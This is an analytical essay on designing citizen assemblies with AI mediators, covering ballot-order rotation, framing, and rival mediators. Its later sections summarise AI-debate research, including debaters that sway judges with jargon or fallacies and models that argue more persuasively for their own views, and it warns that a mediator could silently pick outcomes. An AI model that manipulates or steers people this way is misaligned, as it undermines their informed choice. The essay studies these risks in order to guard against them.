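In a design by Syed and colleagues, a language model may label a statement when its author submits it, but the author sees the label and can contest it before anyone else relies on it. A published formula then selects the statements without a model. They calculate that the formula's selections covered only about 0.035 less of the available reasons than the best possible selection, so the loss from keeping the model out is small. The formula's benefit was also small by this measure, since a random selection covered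 as much when every statement gave a real reason. All of these results come from simulated voters, and the labels themselves could still be wrong.

For the assembly, the mediator would propose each merger of statements, keep the original texts attached, and show the result to their authors. The right to reject a merger needs a limit, because a campaign would use it to keep near-identical statements listed separately. An author could therefore restore a statement only with four co-signers, but wouldn't have to give reasons. If each resident may sign once, at most 20 statements could be restored.

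Votes can help catch wrong mergers that nobody noticed. Before the ranking, a small sample of residents votes on the original statements separately. If 30 out of 100 people vote differently on two merged statements, those statements are not the same issue. But matching votes don't show that a merger was right. People who want a park may all approve both "plant trees" and "build a playground", which are different proposals, so someone still has to read the text.

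### Ranking, cutting and adding late

If merging leaves 120 statements and each vote takes ten seconds, every resident can vote on all of them in 20 minutes. The assembly then doesn't need to predict votes or use a formula to decide which statements each resident sees. The statements should appear in a different random order for each person.

The list still has to become much shorter. With six hours for decisions and 45 minutes per issue, the assembly can decide eight issues. A minimum consensus score won't produce a list that short. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public submitted 275 statements about how AI chatbots should behave, and half scored 0.70 or higher, so a cut-off at that level would have kept nearly 140. When a list is too long, people start to pass on everything towards the end, or they spend less time on each issue as the day goes on.

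Agreement is also a poor guide to importance, because everyone may agree that the site needs bicycle racks without thinking them important. Small and colleagues say that Polis is not good at setting priorities, and at the time they planned to let participants mark statements as important. The assembly could use signatures for this, giving a place on the issue list to any statement that 20 residents sign. Each resident could sign only one statement, so signatures would fill at most five places. The statements with the highest consensus scores would fill the remaining places, except for one that stays open.

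A threshold of 20 is low enough for a minority to get its issue discussed, though it still needs majority support to win the vote. Taiwan's government has used a stricter rule for its "collaborative meetings" between officials and the public. According to PDIS's *The principle of processing collaborative topics in open government collaborative meetings*, officials vote each month on topics from ministries and public petitions, and a topic needs at least half of the votes. The meetings can take two topics a month, plus one or two urgent ones. Topics that an agency proposes about the industries it manages skip the vote and go first. A majority threshold lets the majority keep an awkward subject off the agenda, and in these meetings only officials vote on the topics.

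On Join, the Taiwanese government's participation site, any proposal with 5,000 supporters gets a reasoned response, and the public can reach that threshold without officials' consent. Bertelsmann Stiftung counts 289 of 13,853 proposals, or about 2%, that had reached it by June 2022. One came from a group of businesswomen who wanted Taiwan to lift its restrictions on menstrual cups, which the authorities agreed to in 2017. Officials probably wouldn't have chosen that subject themselves. But the government only has to answer proposals that reach the threshold, not put them to a decision.

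The open place on the issue list is for issues that come up late. If a survey finds asbestos in the old hospital on Saturday night, the assembly has to be able to discuss it on Sunday. But a bloc could hold back a proposal until its opponents have no time to prepare. It helps to require more signatures, say 34, set a deadline of noon on Sunday, and ban proposals that reopen questions the assembly has already decided. If no one uses the place, the assembly gets the 45 minutes back.

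### When the decisions don't fit together

Listing issues separately creates a problem that better ranking can't fix. Polis treats statements as unrelated, so a group can agree to several that contradict one another. Choosing issues one at a time may also miss good compromises, as with the playground, library and garden, but contradiction is worse because the city can't carry out the result.

Suppose a clinic and a housing block would each cost £4 million, and the 99 healthy residents again form three blocs of 33.

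| Question | First bloc | Second bloc | Third bloc | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the clinic? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, 66 to 33 |
| Build the housing? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, 66 to 33 |
| Spend no more than £5 million? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, 66 to 33 |

Although each bloc's answers are consistent with one another, the assembly as a whole has voted to build £8 million worth of buildings and to spend no more than £5 million on them.

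The usual remedy is a final vote on the whole package. But someone has to draft a consistent package first, by dropping the clinic, dropping the housing or lifting the spending limit, and each bloc prefers a different option. The final vote catches the contradiction, but if residents would rather have any of the three packages than none, it also lets the drafter choose which one they get. This is the take-it-or-leave-it power that the right to amend was supposed to remove. A mediator asked to "make the recommendations consistent" would exercise that power in a few seconds, probably without anyone noticing.

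A mechanical rule removes most of the mediator's discretion over what goes on the ballot. The ballot should list every consistent package that can be reached by reversing exactly one of the assembly's decisions, plus the fallback of leaving the site alone for a year, and residents rank them all. Because each of these packages changes only one issue, none needs the three-quarters majority that the assembly requires for bundles. Eight yes-or-no questions allow 256 possible packages but only eight single reversals, so the ballot is manageable. If no single reversal produces a consistent package, the ballot lists those that reverse two decisions, of which there are at most 28. The assembly should also choose its tie-breaking rule beforehand.

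Even then, the drafter still decides which items contradict each other. If the estimate for the clinic rises from £4 million to £5.5 million, the clinic exceeds the spending limit even without the housing, and the clinic-only package drops off the ballot. Someone other than the mediator should therefore estimate the costs, and residents should have the estimates before the first vote.

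## Rotating the order and framing of options

A final ballot on consistent packages still has to list one of them first. If the clinic package is first on all 100 ballots, it may pick up votes from residents who are undecided or in a hurry. Elections have the same problem with candidates' names, so some election officials rotate the order between voters so that no name always has the best position. Nobody seems to have tested rotation with an AI mediator and a real group yet, so ballot-order law and research are the closest guide.

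### How election officials vary the order

Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, describe how three Ohio counties rotated candidates' names on the ballot from one voting precinct to the next. Officials listed the names alphabetically in the first precinct, then moved the top name to the bottom for each precinct after that. With three candidates, each name was at the top in about a third of the precincts.

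California uses a lottery to order candidates' names on the ballot. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) quotes the state's election code, which tells officials to seal each letter of the alphabet in an identical opaque capsule, shake the container "vigorously" and draw the letters one by one. The drawn order replaces the normal alphabet for that election, so Campbell comes before Carlson only if M is drawn before R. For statewide offices, this sets the order in the first of 80 districts, and the top name then moves to the bottom in each following district. City council and school board elections don't rotate the names, so every voter in a race sees the same order.

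A lottery gives all candidates the same chance of getting the top position, but one of them still gets it on every ballot. Rotation lists each candidate first on some of the ballots in the same election.

California adopted its lottery after *Gould v. Grubb* (1975). The state had been listing incumbents first in most statewide elections. The California Supreme Court ruled both this practice and alphabetical order unconstitutional because "a significant advantage accrues to a candidate by virtue of a top ballot position" (quoted by MIT Election Lab). The court relied partly on a study of ten races that found an advantage of at least five percentage points.

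The effect of the order is much harder to correct after a vote. When a losing candidate in Compton, California, complained that officials had not used the proper randomised alphabet, a trial court moved some of the winner's votes to the loser and declared the loser elected. An appeal court reversed the decision. Nobody can tell from the ballots which votes the order caused, so an organiser has to get the order right beforehand.

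Some random methods of ordering options still favour some over others. Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025) describes North Carolina's method, which draws a random starting letter and lists candidates alphabetically from there. The guide's five sample candidates are Cohen, Garcia, Li, Tawa and Williams. Tawa comes first if the draw produces any of the eight letters from M to T, a 31% chance, while Williams comes first only for U, V or W, a 12% chance. North Carolina also decides at random whether to reverse the alphabet, which narrows the candidates' chances of coming first to between 17% and 25%. An organiser can avoid the problem by shuffling the options directly instead of drawing a letter.

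Since 1979, Tasmania has used a more careful rotation, named after Neil Robson, the politician who promoted it. Voters there number the candidates in order of preference, and some number straight down the column, which officials call a linear vote. Hawkey (2008), in *A discussion paper on Robson rotation in Tasmania*, shows the five versions of a five-candidate column: ABCDE, BDAEC, CAEBD, DEBCA and ECDAB. Each candidate occupies each position once, and the sequence of candidates below the top name also changes. Printers stack the ballots so that consecutive voters get different versions.

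### How much the top position is worth

Miller and Krosnick used Ohio's rotation as an experiment. They compared each candidate's votes across ballot positions in 118 races in 1992 and found significant order effects in 57 (48%). Chance alone would have produced about six. Being listed first nearly always helped, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. The effect was stronger when the ballot did not show party labels, when newspapers had barely covered the race, and when no incumbent was running.

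One explanation for the advantage of being listed first on a ballot is that people look for reasons to vote for each candidate in turn, get tired, and find fewer reasons for the later ones. The bias usually reverses when people hear a list instead of reading it, so a mediator that reads options aloud may favour the last one. Rotation works in either case, because the organiser does not have to know which position has the advantage.

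Estimates of the size of the effect vary across other studies. The largest well-known estimate is probably wrong. It holds that George W. Bush gained about 9.5 points in California in 2000 from being listed first instead of last, and the Center for Civic Design still cites it, rounded to 10. Ho and Imai explain that California drew one random order and then rotated it through districts numbered from north to south. With seven candidates, Bush was at the top in only 11 or 12 districts, and these happened to have more registered Republicans than the districts where he was last. Party registration, which ballot order cannot affect, showed almost the same pattern as his votes. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all other positions, the estimate fell to about one point and was not statistically significant.

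Researchers analysed 473 candidates in 80 California races from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, being listed first on the ballot raised Democrats' vote share by 0.05 percentage points and lowered Republicans' by 0.06, both far too small to distinguish from zero. Minor-party candidates gained a few tenths of a point. In party primaries, where every candidate has the same party label, Democrats and Republicans gained about two points. Candidates for the one nonpartisan office gained about two points in general elections and more than three in primaries.

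The objection to the Bush estimate applies less to Ohio, where the order changed from precinct to precinct across thousands of them. Miller and Krosnick tested whether precincts with different orders differed in size or turnout and found significant differences in only two of 159 tests. The two studies agree about the best-known candidates, since none of the three main presidential candidates in 1992 gained detectably from being listed first in Ohio. They disagree about major-party candidates for the Senate and the House of Representatives.

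Texas is a useful comparison because each county draws its own ballot order, so one unlucky draw cannot distort the whole result. In *The Ballot Order Effect is Huge*, Grant studied 24 statewide contests in the 2014 primaries and runoffs. He found large effects in most of them, especially for judges and other lesser-known offices, but not in a few high-profile races.

Not every study finds an advantage in being listed first. MIT Election Lab cites an analysis of California's 1998 general election in which candidates gained from being listed last about as often as from being listed first.

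A two-point gain from being listed first matters only if it changes who wins. In *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, Koppell and Steen studied New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, which rotated the order of names by precinct. They found that being listed first helped candidates in 71 of 79 contests, and that in seven of those the gain was larger than the winning margin.

Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, directly measured the effect on winners in 7,846 California city council and school district races. The candidate listed first won 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected without order effects. First-listed candidates therefore won about one in ten of the races they would otherwise have lost. A fair lottery set the ballot order in these races, but the order was not rotated, so the lottery decided who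 benefited without reducing the benefit. Candidates who won from the top position were more likely to lose the next election, which suggests that some of them were weaker candidates.

*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) extended the same archive to 29,076 local elections between 1995 and 2021. Being listed first on the ballot added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the chance of winning. This is close to Meredith and Salant's result, but the two datasets overlap, so it does not independently confirm it. Among non-incumbents, the gain in vote share was larger for non-white candidates (1.9 points) than for white candidates (1.2 points).

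The order of options may hardly affect residents who have discussed housing and a clinic all weekend, since they resemble voters in a presidential race. Rotation is most useful when people have had no time to form a view of the options, as with four statements that a mediator wrote a minute ago. Those statements are more like unknown candidates for judge with no party labels. It is less clear that order matters for separate yes-or-no questions, because research on ballot propositions in Texas and California found no effect from their order.

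### Why three orders are not enough

Suppose three options rotate so that a third of voters see ABC, a third see BCA and a third see CAB. Each option appears first equally often. If A then loses or the organiser withdraws it, the remaining orders are BC, BC and CB, so B is listed before C on two-thirds of the ballots.

Using all six possible orders solves this. Without A, the orders ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA become BC, CB, BC, BC, CB and CB, so B and C each come first in three of the six.

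Robson rotation has a similar flaw. In the five-candidate example, the only ballot version with B at the top has D second. When B drops out, every linear vote for B goes to D, who then has the linear votes from two of the five versions.

The Australian Capital Territory also uses the system. In a sample of ballots from its 1998 election, 22.6% were linear within a party's column, and its electoral commission concluded that linear votes had helped to elect two members. Printing every possible order would have taken 120 versions for a column of five candidates and 5,040 for a column of seven. The territory settled on 60 and 420 versions instead. There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to fill the first three places from five candidates, and each appears once. With seven candidates there are 210 ways, and each appears twice. The system therefore shares linear votes equally down to the third preference.

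Tasmania had less need for this. Hawkey found that 8.3% of major-party ballots in two districts were linear in 2006, but only about 1% of all ballots were linear in elections with a single column of names. One solution he considered was doubling the number of versions by keeping each top name and reversing the names below it. With three candidates, this produces all six orders. *Proportional Representation*, by the Electoral Council of Australia and New Zealand, now lists twice as many versions as candidates for Tasmania's House of Assembly, but still one version per candidate for local councils.

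An assembly can have this problem even if no option is eliminated, because the Schulze method compares every pair of options. Suppose 24 of the 100 residents rank the options in the order listed, roughly the rate in the Australian Capital Territory, and the other 76 think about their choice. Simple rotation uses the orders housing–park–clinic, park–clinic–housing and clinic–housing–park.

| Park against clinic | Three orders | All six orders |
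|---|---|---|
| 76 residents who consider the options | 35 to 41 | 35 to 41 |
| 24 residents who rank straight down | 16 to 8 | 12 to 12 |
| Total | **51** to 49 | 47 to **53** |

With three orders, the park beats the clinic even though most residents who thought about the choice prefer the clinic. The 24 careless ballots put the park ahead of the clinic, the clinic ahead of housing, and housing ahead of the park, each by 16 to 8. Simple rotation has created this majority cycle, which reflects nobody's opinion.

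Four options would need 24 orders for complete balance, but four well-chosen orders are enough for a pairwise count. In the earlier budget example, the final ballot would have four entries: clinic only, housing only, both with a higher spending limit, and waiting a year. The organiser could print 25 ballots in each of these orders:

1. Clinic, housing, wait, both
2. Housing, both, clinic, wait
3. Both, wait, housing, clinic
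4. Wait, clinic, both, housing

Each entry appears once in each position, and in any pair, each entry comes before the other twice. The pairs balance because the third order is the reverse of the first, and the fourth is the reverse of the second. But if the count eliminates the weakest option and transfers its votes, these four orders are not enough, because removing the clinic leaves housing at the top of two of them. For that kind of count, the organiser should print all 24 orders four times and use the four listed here for the remaining ballots.

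### Rotating what a mediator writes

The same method works for wording. The mediator has to introduce the hospital site somehow, and "vacant public land", "the neighbourhood's old hospital" and "the largest open space in the district" each favour a different option. If the same number of tables hear each introduction, no single description dominates the assembly.

The wording can also alternate between gains and losses. "The plan keeps 60% of the site open" and "the plan builds over 40% of the site" describe the same plan, but the choice between them may influence the mediator as well as the residents. In the 2026 experiment on six language models, switching between gain and loss wording often changed a model's answer. Giving the mediator each version for half of its drafts would be safer.

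The organiser can also vary the order of residents' opinions in the mediator's input, because that order can bias the summary. The Habermas Machine generates 64 drafts for each table in the first round, so the software could shuffle the five opinions before each draft, which would put each person's opinion first about 13 times. Residents would not notice the shuffling, and it would take almost no extra computation.

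For 100 residents at 20 tables, a full plan could look like this:

| What varies | Versions | Who gets a version | How many get each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of three options on the ballot | 6 | Each resident | 16 or 17 |
| Description of the site | 3 | Each table | 7, 7 and 6 |
| Gain or loss wording | 2 | Each table | 10 and 10 |
| Order of opinions given to the mediator | New shuffle each time | Each draft | – |

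The 100 ballots do not divide evenly among the six orders, but if the four left over use two orders and their reverses, every pair of options stays balanced. The uneven split of descriptions is also minor. If each description adds five points to the option it favours at the tables that hear it, an option favoured at seven tables gains 1.75 points overall and one favoured at six gains 1.5.

People at the same table should hear the same description, because they will repeat it to one another. With only 20 tables to assign, the mistake behind the Bush estimate is easy to repeat. If residents sit with their neighbours and the descriptions rotate in order from table 1 to table 20, one description may go mostly to people who live near the hospital.

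To prevent this, the organiser could take a private vote first and rank the tables by their support for the clinic. The three tables with the most support would draw lots for the three descriptions, then the next three tables would do the same, and so on. The last two tables would draw two of the three descriptions. Each description then goes to tables with a similar range of starting views.

Residents should be able to check the draw that sets the order of options. Software repeats a shuffle exactly if it starts from the same number, called a seed, and residents could roll dice in the hall to choose that number. The Center for Civic Design prefers bingo cages and lottery machines to computers, partly because it says a computer will not produce the same result twice, but this does not apply to software that reuses a seed. The draw should take place after the list of options closes, just as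 the Center advises officials to publish the ballot order only after the deadline for candidates.

### What rotation costs

Meredith and Salant write that rotation is expensive and confuses voters, and that officials should use it only where order significantly affects who wins, but they give no cost figure. Hawkey's list of problems helps explain the expense. More versions mean more printing errors and more time for checking, which is a particular problem when postal ballots have to go out early. Every bundle of 100 ballots also needs an even mix of versions, or polling places will differ from one another. If one party has three candidates and another has four, a ballot needs 12 versions to treat both columns fairly.

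Reordering options on a screen takes almost no effort, but it can introduce counting errors. When a resident chooses the second item on the page, the software must match that position to the option shown there. A mistake in that step would give votes to the wrong option, perhaps without anyone noticing. Before the assembly, staff should cast a test ballot in every version and confirm the totals by hand.

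Confusion is the more likely problem at a table. If one resident says "I like the second one", her neighbours may have a different option second on their ballots. The ballot should therefore give each option a fixed name or colour and no number. Rotation can also make similar options harder to tell apart. In Alaska's 2026 Senate race, two candidates were named Dan Sullivan, and the state's rotation could have placed them next to each other. The incumbent sued to remove the challenger, but the Alaska Supreme Court let both stay. The ballot distinguished them by their labels, with the word "Incumbent" after one name. Such labels need as much scrutiny as the order, because they appear on every version of the ballot.

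### Where rotation stops helping

Suppose residents are evenly split between housing and the clinic, and whichever option is listed first gains five percentage points. If housing is first on every ballot, it wins 55 to 45. With rotation, housing gets 55% on half the ballots and 45% on the other half, so the total is 50–50.

Rotation only works if the two options gain equally from being first. They may not, since Freeder and colleagues found that first place helped some candidates more than others. If housing and the clinic would otherwise tie, but first place adds two points to housing's share and six to the clinic's, housing gets 52% when it is first and 44% when the clinic is. With rotation, the clinic then wins 52 to 48.

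The organiser can count the ballots separately by version, but an assembly is too small to measure effects like these. With 50 ballots in each of two versions, chance alone often produces gaps of 10 percentage points. The organiser can still use the separate counts to spot a serious fault, such as an option that gets no votes whenever it is last on the screen.

Rotation does not resolve a majority cycle either. In the example with three blocs, the option that entered the voting last always won. If a third of the tables used each sequence, each option would win at a third of the tables, so the assembly would be tied. The mediator could no longer pick the winner by choosing the sequence, but the residents would still need another way to decide.

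The most serious limit of rotation is that it covers only the descriptions someone has written. Suppose the mediator describes a site as "vacant public land" and as "the largest open space in the district", and the software assigns each description to ten of the 20 tables. The first favours housing and the second favours the park, but no table hears the site described as the neighbourhood's old hospital, which would favour the clinic. A check of the rotation would find nothing wrong, because the two descriptions are used equally often. The missing description has to come from the residents or from a rival mediator.

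### One shared text or several versions

Rotating descriptions also means that residents no longer all get the same text. Those who meet over lunch may find that they have been answering what sound like different questions. A resident may also object that the organiser deliberately gave her a one-sided description. Giving another table the opposite description does little to answer her objection, because her own opinion may still have shifted.

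The alternative is to show everyone all the descriptions. Three descriptions of 60 words each take about a minute to read. Everyone then discusses the same text and can see that there is more than one way to describe the site. Residents can also notice what each description leaves out, which is almost impossible for someone who sees only one. The descriptions still have to appear in some order, so the six possible orders should be rotated among residents.

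Showing everyone all the descriptions also has weaknesses. Some people will read only the first, and a long list would make this worse. Three slanted descriptions may not add up to a balanced view, since one may be more memorable than the others. Giving each group a different description is better for measuring how much each one sways people, because the organiser can compare the groups. But, as with the steering test, one assembly has too few tables for a reliable comparison.

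It therefore makes sense to show participants a single description in trials before the event, where they know they are taking part in an experiment, and all the descriptions at the assembly itself. Gain and loss wording doesn't need to rotate there, because one sentence can include both: "The plan keeps 60% of the site open and builds on the other 40%." The order of the options on each ballot should still rotate, since that leaves the text the same for everyone.

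Residents should see the descriptions before the discussion starts and be able to add one under the signature rule used for amendments, which would cap additions at ten. Limiting each description to 60 words would keep the list short enough to read carefully, at under 800 words, or about four minutes.

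## Using competing or adversarial mediators

A rival mediator might supply a description that the first mediator never wrote, which rotation can't do. It might also catch a slanted summary or a misquoted resident. No published trial seems to have tested competing AI mediators in a real assembly, so the case for them rests on economic theory, framing experiments and experiments in which AI systems argue in front of a judge.

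### Three designs

In parallel drafting, several mediators write for the same table and the residents choose between the results:

1. Every mediator receives the same question and the residents' opinions in their original words.
2. Each writes a draft of at most 130 words without seeing the others.
3. Residents read the drafts without the suppliers' names, in an order that varies from person to person.
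4. Any two members of the table may add a text of their own.
5. Everyone ranks all the texts.

The Habermas Machine's 16 drafts are not competition of this kind, because one model writes them all and one reward model chooses between them.

With a critic, a second mediator looks for faults in the first one's draft:

1. The first mediator writes a draft.
2. The critic reads the draft and the original opinions, and lists up to three objections. Each objection must quote the faulty sentence or the opinion that the draft left out.
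3. The first mediator revises the draft or explains why it has not.
4. Residents see the objections and both versions, then vote.

This is narrower than the devil's-advocate messages in the hiring experiment, which challenged the group's view. A critic challenges only the mediator's text.

With advocates, each bloc has a mediator of its own:

1. Blocs form by collecting signatures, as they do for striking mediators.
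2. Each bloc instructs an advocate and approves its case before anyone else reads it.
3. Each advocate answers the others once.
4. A drafter that works for no bloc writes a joint statement and a list of points still in dispute.
5. Each bloc checks the description of its own position, and then everyone votes.

The drafter has the most discretion here, and using a formula does not necessarily make the drafter neutral. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) simulates a mediator that proposes compromise texts to pairs of coalitions, and envisages each coalition using its own copy. The mediator picks the text with the smallest total distance from the two coalitions' positions, with each distance weighted by the coalition's size. This does not produce a weighted average, although the paper describes it as one. Suppose 60 residents want £4 million for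 the clinic and 20 want £2 million. The weighted average is £3.5 million, but the formula as written gives £4 million, which is what the larger bloc asked for. To get the average, the mediator would have to minimise squared distances. An organiser should work through a small example like this before accepting any drafter's rule as a compromise.

### Why competition might bring out more information

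*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competing parties will between them reveal everything relevant. In the paper's model, the parties can withhold facts but can't invent them, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they report.

Suppose the housing advocate has a survey that found asbestos in the old hospital. A resident who knows that the survey exists, and that the advocate wants housing, can infer from the advocate's silence that the findings are bad for housing, so she doesn't need a second advocate. A resident who has never heard of the survey can't make this inference, so somebody has to tell her. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between advocates may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is not generally sufficient when she isn't. It works better for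 an uninformed decision-maker if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The clinic's advocate will mention the asbestos if it hurts only housing. But if it makes all three projects more expensive, none of their advocates has a reason to bring it up, though an advocate for leaving the site alone would.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) showed that competition can increase or decrease how much people reveal. It also identified a condition under which competing parties always reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Roughly, each party must be able to add any further information that the parties could produce together, whatever the others reveal. An assembly would break this condition by giving only one mediator the cost estimates, so all the mediators need the same documents and opinions. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal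 spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) found that greater competition tended to increase information in a related model where the parties had a very wide choice of what to investigate and reveal.

Rival drafts most resemble the model in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), where each party wants the decision-maker to pick its own proposal and discloses more about it as the number of rivals grows. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) also found, in a laboratory experiment, that two competing senders revealed more in total than one.

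The assumptions behind these models don't automatically hold for language models. A language model can make up a cost figure, which breaks the assumption that residents can check every claim. Each factual claim should therefore cite a document or an opinion, and staff should remove any claim that doesn't. Another assumption is that the parties want to win, but a mediator whose training rewards agreeable statements has no particular reason to expose a rival's omission unless it is instructed to.

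### Experiments on AI debate

The idea of having AI systems argue for a human audience comes largely from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, an agent recommends a holiday in Alaska and its opponent recommends Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare everything about the two places.

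The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues themselves worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. They also noted that a debate follows a single line of argument, while many judgments require weighing several, and that people can easily be sceptical about complex moral questions. The choice between rents, green space and waiting times is such a judgment. Debate looks better suited to the factual disputes within it, such as whether a clinic would cost £4 million.

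On factual questions, two opposing advisers seem to help more than one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. The judges were right in 70.1% of 448 debate sessions, compared with 60.0% of 448 sessions with a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned side. The gap was smaller for sceptical judges (69.0% against 64.3%) and could have been due to chance.

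Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Each question had only two possible answers, so 57.6% is only modestly better than chance. A more capable single adviser may be worse than a less capable one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an earlier finding that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

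Debate also made groups more accurate, but discussing it afterwards did not. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Among participants who then discussed the debate with one another, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. An assembly has other reasons to hold a discussion, but on a factual dispute it would be sensible to take a private vote as soon as residents have read both sides.

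Debate can also reward the better persuader. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device, such as extra length, jargon or fallacious reasoning. The device moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right, and only 30% of participants could identify which side had used it. That shift is larger than the five-point tolerance suggested for steering. The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary debate, because the researchers told the models to use these devices and kept only debates in which at least one of six AI judges had changed its verdict.

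Participants were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of that gap may come from the stories themselves.

The closest experiment to the hospital question used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with an AI model as the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded which side each model took when asked directly, then found that the models were more persuasive when they argued for that side. If one model plays all three advocates, it may therefore argue most persuasively for the bloc it favours. The judge also favoured whoever spoke second, the opposite of the pattern in the detective stories. An organiser can deal with both problems by rotating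 the models between blocs and the speaking order between tables.

None of these experiments shows that debate improves decisions when there is no correct answer, because there was nothing to score the decisions against.

### When rival frames cancel out

Research on public opinion is more helpful on questions of value. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked people whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. About 85% said yes when the question began with the importance of free speech, and about 45% when it began with the risk of violence. Earlier framing experiments had mostly shown people one frame at a time. When Sniderman and Theriault presented opposing frames together, people were more likely to choose the side that matched their existing principles.

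This is encouraging for an assembly, but incomplete. Residents who hear both frames are harder to manipulate, but they can decide in line with the principles they arrived with without reconsidering them.

Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, varied the strength of the frames as well as their number. They used pretests to identify which arguments people considered strong, then showed participants different combinations of arguments about managing urban growth and about an extremist rally. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out. A strong frame beat a weak one, and repeating the weak frame did little to help. A weak frame could even backfire against a strong one, apparently because it drew attention to how poor the case was.

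Equal space doesn't give each side equal influence. Suppose the housing advocate writes about families on a waiting list and the clinic's advocate writes about "integrated service delivery". Both get 100 words, but the clinic's case is weaker, and more words of the same kind wouldn't fix it. The clinic's supporters need the right to replace the argument with a better one, such as the length of the bus journey to the nearest doctor. So each bloc should approve its advocate's case before the other blocs see it.

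In these experiments, a "strong" frame is one that an audience finds persuasive. A frame based on an exaggerated fear can be strong, so testing frames for strength can't replace checking whether they are true.

### When every mediator misses the same thing

Competition only helps if the rivals have different blind spots. Suppose each mediator has a 20% chance of omitting an important frame. If three mediators make this mistake independently, the chance that all of them omit it is

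$$0.2^3 = 0.008$$

or less than 1%. Now suppose that one time in ten, a common cause makes every mediator omit it. For each mediator to keep the same overall error rate of 20%, its chance of omitting the frame the rest of the time must be one in nine, since $0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.2$. The chance that all three omit it is then

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101$$

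or about 13 times as high, although no single mediator has become any worse.

| Number of mediators | All omit the frame, independent errors | All omit the frame, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

When the mediators' errors have a common cause, adding a second mediator removes most of the risk that competition can remove, and adding the next three removes almost none. If each of the eight issues in the weekend assembly has one important frame, the chance that at least one of those frames is missing from every draft is about 6% if errors are independent and 57% if they have a common cause.

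Competing mediators can easily share a source of bias by accident. One person may write all the prompts, or one program may summarise the opinions before any mediator receives them. Rival products may also run on the same underlying model. Even changing vendors may not be enough, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases across model families.

Some direct evidence suggests that mixing models helps. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss the debates. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed-model panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of single-model panels went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that may be due to chance. In the single-model panels, judges with a correct minority view abandoned it more often than judges with a mistaken one. The reverse was true in the mixed panels. However, the researchers also gave the mixed panels a range of demographic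 personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement. Judging facts accurately is also a different task from noticing a missing frame.

An assembly should use at least two mediators, built on models from different developers, with prompts written by different people who have not seen each other's work. Two brands that share a model count as one. Every mediator should read the original opinions rather than a shared summary. A person should write at least one description of each issue. If the issue concerns a hospital, for example, this could be a local nurse or a longtime neighbor. That person is probably more useful than a third mediator, because they are unlikely to have the same blind spots as a language model.

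Before the event, the organiser can check whether the mediators' errors have a common cause. In each of the 50 test sets of opinions used in the steering test, one resident could raise an unusual consideration, such as ambulance access. All three mediators should omit it in fewer than one set on average if they make errors independently at the 20% rate, but in about five if their errors have the common cause described here. Three or more joint omissions would be good evidence that the mediators share a weakness. The test can't detect a frame that nobody thought to include, which is another reason to let residents add descriptions.

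### What competition costs

Three drafts the length of the Habermas Machine's statements come to about 380 words, or two minutes of reading. Three advocates who each write a 100-word case and a 100-word reply produce 600 words, or about three minutes. Asking questions takes much longer. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, where judges could question the debaters, averaged 11 minutes, which is a quarter of the 45 minutes the assembly has for each issue and adds up to nearly an hour and a half across all eight. A critic is quick enough to use on every issue, but it would make sense to save advocates for issues where a first private vote is close.

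A strict word limit also removes the simplest rhetorical advantage, writing more than the other side. Asking residents to write down the evidence that matters most to them before they vote may help. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But more careful readers may have been more likely to mention evidence, so asking for it might not change anyone's accuracy.

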